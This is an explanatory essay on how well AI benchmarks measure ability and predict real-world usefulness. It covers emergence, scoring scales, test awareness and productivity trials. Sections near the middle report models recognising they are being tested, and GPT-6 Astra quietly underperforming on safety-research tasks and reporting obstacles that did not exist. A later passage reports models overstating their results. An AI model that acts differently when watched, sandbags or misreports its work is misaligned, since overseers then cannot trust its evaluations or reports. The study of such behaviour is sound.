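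The review found at least one weakness in nearly every paper, but a benchmark can omit one good practice and still work. For example, the experts judged GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for that kind of mathematics, but thought claims about logical reasoning in general needed more support. They assessed what the papers reported and didn't retest the benchmarks, and their sample left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

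### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

Researchers present some benchmarks as measures of abilities much broader than school mathematics. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure an ability such as "language understanding" in general. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. It has a room for carrots, another for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

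Their main examples, GLUE and ImageNet, are no longer current. GLUE's developers asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and rejected some for practical reasons such as licensing. The remaining tasks were all in English and mostly involved classifying sentences or pairs of sentences. None tested whether a model could work out what a speaker implied without saying it, which is an important part of understanding language.

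ImageNet's pictures had a similar problem. In a 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A search in Hindi for weddings, or even for spice, would have produced very different pictures.

Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks to a benchmark would solve the problem, because it would still leave out almost all possible tasks. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined practical jobs, such as transcribing speech. To study broader abilities, they suggest designing test cases around particular skills, analysing errors, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

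The best reply is that a test can reveal a general ability without including every use of it, just as pollsters can measure public opinion without interviewing everyone. Pollsters sample from a known population, however, and nobody has a list of all language tasks to sample from. The reply therefore depends on whether scores on some tasks predict scores on different ones.

Tests often do measure the ability they are named after. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined each model's results on many benchmarks into a single number and used it to predict the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a typical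 62% for an individual benchmark.

This is good evidence that broad scores contain information about more than the tasks behind them. It doesn't fully answer Raji and colleagues, because people chose the time-horizon tasks too, and developers may have trained their models for similar work. A claim of general ability is reasonable for the kinds of task where such predictions have succeeded, but much weaker for a language or job that none of the tests resemble.

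### How a scoring rule can create a sudden jump

Researchers have described some abilities of language models as emergent, meaning that they were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. This is a safety concern because a dangerous ability might appear without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

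Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, then

accuracy = p¹⁰

If the tester counts wrong digits instead, the average is 10(1 − p).

| Chance of getting each digit right | Completely correct answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
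| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy per digit improves by the same amount from each row to the next. The last column falls steadily, while the middle column barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test makes that rise look even more sudden, because a model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will probably score zero on 100 questions.

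Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models, which are long outdated. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew, but scores improved smoothly under a measure that gave partial credit. When they added more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those metrics.

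Partial credit based on the number of wrong digits ignores the size of the error. An answer of 1,234 instead of 8,234 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

Some jumps remain under smoother metrics, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines two multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability that a model gives to the right option. Performance stayed near the level of guessing until the model's training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The scoring rule therefore explains many sudden jumps but probably not all.

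Even when a jump in score comes from the scoring rule, it may matter in practice. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, so a model that steadily makes fewer mistakes could still suddenly become useful for such tasks.

### Why the slope has no natural unit

The shape of a curve of benchmark scores over time depends partly on how many easy and hard questions the benchmark contains. A steepening or flattening curve therefore may not mean that progress is speeding up or slowing down, though people often read it that way.

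Suppose problems come in four levels of difficulty, and each year's model solves one more level than the last. Benchmark A has 10, 60, 20 and 10 questions at the four levels, while benchmark B has 10, 10, 20 and 60.

| Year | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The same models' progress seems to slow down on A and speed up on B. Both benchmarks rank the models correctly, but neither can show whether the second year's progress was larger than the fourth's. Even the four levels only give an order, since the steps from level 1 to level 2 and from level 3 to level 4 need not be the same size.

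The same percentage can also mean different things on different tests, and when it does, an average of the scores has no clear meaning. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat might want at least 99%.

### Inferring an ability from many scores

Ho and colleagues try to put all models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a single number, C, describes a model's capability, and that a benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

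score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4 has 1.60. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts about 88% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on. It can therefore track progress for longer than any one benchmark stays useful.

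The units are still arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark, WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In terms of time horizons, the length of task models can complete doubles about every four months. Hours are a more natural unit, but the accuracy of the conversion depends on how closely the two measures are linked.

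A single number also leaves out differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The number depends on the choice of tests as well, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding any questions.

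Factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human intelligence, allows for several abilities:

score on a test = L₁f₁ + L₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is a hidden ability of the model, and each L is how strongly the test depends on that ability. Factor analysis assumes that a few such abilities explain why scores rise and fall together. But language models vary enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better on almost everything. Kearns argues that the main "ability" researchers find this way is often just a proxy for size. Computer scientists often use a related method, principal component analysis. It has no error term, so they may mistake the quirks of particular tests for abilities.

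Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores along an S-shaped curve, with some error. The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 19 tasks, such as tracking objects as they are swapped and recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after removing the effect of size. A language model that does well for its size on one task therefore tends to do well on others, which makes it hard to show that the tasks measure separate abilities.

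In ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the new model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. This improvement seems to come from the S-shaped curve, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Kearns attributes it to separating size from ability, but the main factors in the new model were still correlated with size.

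The new model predicted scores on tasks it had not been fitted to with a mean squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), so it isn't yet clear that the new model finds abilities that carry over better to other tests.

None of these methods can show which ability a factor represents. A factor shared by logic and mathematics tasks might be reasoning or skill at following long instructions. To tell these apart, researchers would need new tests that require one without the other.

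### Models that respond to the test itself

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test much as it would elsewhere, which it may not do if it can recognise a test. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, its researchers translated some of the model's activations into English and found signs, though not proof, that it had recognised tests without saying so. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Researchers could check this by suppressing the activations that represent this recognition and running the test again.

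OpenAI's recent models raise the same problem. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to mention in its written reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra independently, thought this made its own results less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests, according to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Good behaviour in a safety test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use if the model can tell the two apart.

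A model can also perform below its ability. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once they switched to another model.

To investigate, they wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on improving AI capabilities, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

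Open refusals explain little of this difference. The gap was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 points after the researchers also removed cases in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when they removed every case in which Astra expressed even brief ethical doubt. This links the weaker work to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it, since the tasks that raised doubts may have differed in other ways.

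OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research. OpenAI's simplest explanation for the gap is that Astra was too cautious, and telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the programs that graded Astra's answers in training sometimes favoured quietly doing less over refusing or doing the whole task, but the researchers couldn't establish that this caused the gap.

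Someone who saw only the safety version would have underestimated Astra's ability, and even 16% may understate it. Paired tasks can expose a gap like this when it doesn't show in the model's written reasoning, but only if researchers think to vary the detail that affects the model's behaviour.

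## How test scores compare with performance in real work

Even a sound test of a real ability may be a poor predictor of how useful a model will be at work. Transfer is the degree to which ability shown on a test carries over to real work. Researchers can measure it by giving a model's output to the people who would have to use it, or by checking whether people get more done with the model's help.

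### What tests leave out

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR, the non-profit organisation that built one well-known set of test tasks, on how those tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

Most benchmarks have similar gaps. A test has to fix the right answer in advance, whereas a client who asks for a better website may not know what she wants until she sees a draft. Real work also depends on a long, unwritten history, such as why a company's software stores dates in an odd way. It involves other people, who leave out information and change their minds. Someone also has to check the result, which takes almost no effort in a benchmark.

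The cost of checking can cancel the benefit of a fairly good model. Suppose a job takes a person T minutes, the model gets it right with probability p, and checking its work takes c minutes. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, then

expected time with the model = c + (1 − p)T

The model saves time only if checking its output takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the job. If the job takes a person an hour and the model succeeds half the time, checking has to take less than 30 minutes.

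### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR (2026) measured how often working programmers would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had just abandoned because of faulty tests and contamination. Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 fixes from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the fixes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

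Reviewers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

adjusted rate = share of the model's fixes accepted / 0.68

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some were only badly written, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program.

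The result shows that a score of 60% didn't mean a model could resolve 60% of a project's problems without help. The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt each, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. There was also some sign that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR looked only at models that had been the best at their release.

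### Whether AI made experienced developers faster

AI-generated code can save a programmer time even if it needs more work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested whether AI saved time in practice. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

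Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. The best models of the time could resolve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. People's estimates are still hard to interpret. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls that October, estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. On the company's own index of benchmarks, its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is about one person's speed and the second is about a company's progress, but METR also regarded the polls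 as very weak evidence.

The slowdown METR found is not a general result. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at three companies and found that those with an AI code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks. Experience alone does not explain the slowdown either, since Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the gains went to the more experienced ones. METR's developers may have had less to gain because they already knew their projects so well.

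METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

These figures probably understate the benefit. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for the first but makes no difference to the second. AI saves 25% overall, but the trial will find no saving if the developer submits only the second task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from joining.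 It thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

### More code and fewer extra releases

Faster coding doesn't bring an equal increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing users of AI tools with similar developers. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents they could direct, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

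According to MIT Sloan, this extra activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. If we give the two equal weight for illustration, the standard formula with this elasticity is

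output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work AI does and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26%, because human effort would still limit it.

The developers chose when to start using AI, so some may have started just before a busy project. Releases can also come months after the code, so the gap may narrow over time. But the direction of the result fits METR's review, since code that a maintainer sends back counts as activity without adding to the finished product.

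### Medical advice from a chatbot

A patient may have no way to judge a model's diagnosis, whereas a programmer can at least test its code. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a possible cause and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, or any other source they liked.

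| | Found a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with help from a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The models contained the relevant knowledge, but much of it went unused in conversation. Some people left out important symptoms, and others didn't adopt the model's correct suggestions.

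Bean, Payne and colleagues also found that neither standard medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. Researchers still use simulated patients because they are cheap. *MedDialBench* (2026), for example, tests how well models diagnose patients who behave in difficult ways. It covers more of a consultation than an exam does, but only a study with real people can show whether its scores predict their outcomes. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would change the result even without any gain in medical knowledge.

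### How quickly a gap can close

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, when models were already doing well on many coding and reasoning benchmarks. Results like these can go out of date within a year.

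In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the index, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still failed on most projects, and the index doesn't cover finding clients or discussing changes with them. But the 2025 figure was a poor guide to how agents would perform a year later.

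### High scores in mathematics

In mathematics, high benchmark scores reflected an ability that carried over to research. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI revised the problems between the two results, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but a revision is very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

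A high score could still have come from leaked problems or from a skill that works only on test questions. Proofs of long-open theorems are much better evidence, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

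AI research has been harder for models than these results might suggest. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

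An earlier METR experiment also found small gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, though it called this figure very uncertain.

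Both tests set a high standard. Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had already succeeded, and most human attempts to invent one fail too. A program can measure the quality of a training method, much as Lean can check a proof, so the lack of a clear score can't fully explain the results. Testing an idea about training takes far more computation than checking a proof, which allows less trial and error.

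### Time horizons as a unit

Percentages on different benchmarks have no common unit. METR tries to provide one by measuring how long tasks take people, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

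chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The time horizon h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.7, the agent has about a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, so its horizon at 80% reliability is about half an hour.

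The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

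In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

The exact numbers depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Long horizons were especially uncertain because few tasks were long enough to test them. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) described a model whose horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR created its newer tasks partly in response to this problem.

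METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security, and come with clear instructions. The people METR timed were new to each task, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Epoch AI also warns that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

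METR's November report included some tasks of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

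### Horizons inside AI companies

Companies have begun to publish similar figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The horizon for this work is therefore roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of the 27-hour horizon METR found on its own tasks.

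In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam puts the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than the horizons Naam gets by extrapolating METR's results from an index of benchmark scores. The comparison is rough because it uses extrapolated horizons and because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

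Some of the gap comes from whose completion times are used. An expert who knows a company's code may finish in an hour what takes a capable newcomer much longer, and Naam cites estimates that this could account for a factor of up to ten. That would leave a factor of three or four for everything else, including unclear goals and work that looks finished but isn't. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that OpenAI's researchers often have to supervise agents closely because work that seems complete can need substantial correction.

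### Why the gap can run in either direction

The gap between test scores and performance in real work varies by domain, and even between tasks in one job. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. No single correction to a benchmark score would accurately predict performance on all three kinds of task.

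Tests can also underestimate what a model can do at work. An agent can fail a hidden coding test because of an unstated requirement that it could have asked a colleague about in a real job. OpenAI notes that people had often discussed the original coding problems at length. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that can only solve every FrontierMath problem from one that can also help prove the Riemann hypothesis, because both would score close to 100%.

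How easily answers can be checked also affects whether a test score understates or overstates a model's usefulness. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one of every 1,000 independent attempts. It would score 0.1% on a test that allowed one attempt, but in 3,000 attempts it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one correct proof (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and a proof checker could pick it out automatically. A patient who gets several possible diagnoses from a chatbot has no such checker, so a model with a much higher score may be less useful to her than the first model is to someone who needs a proof.
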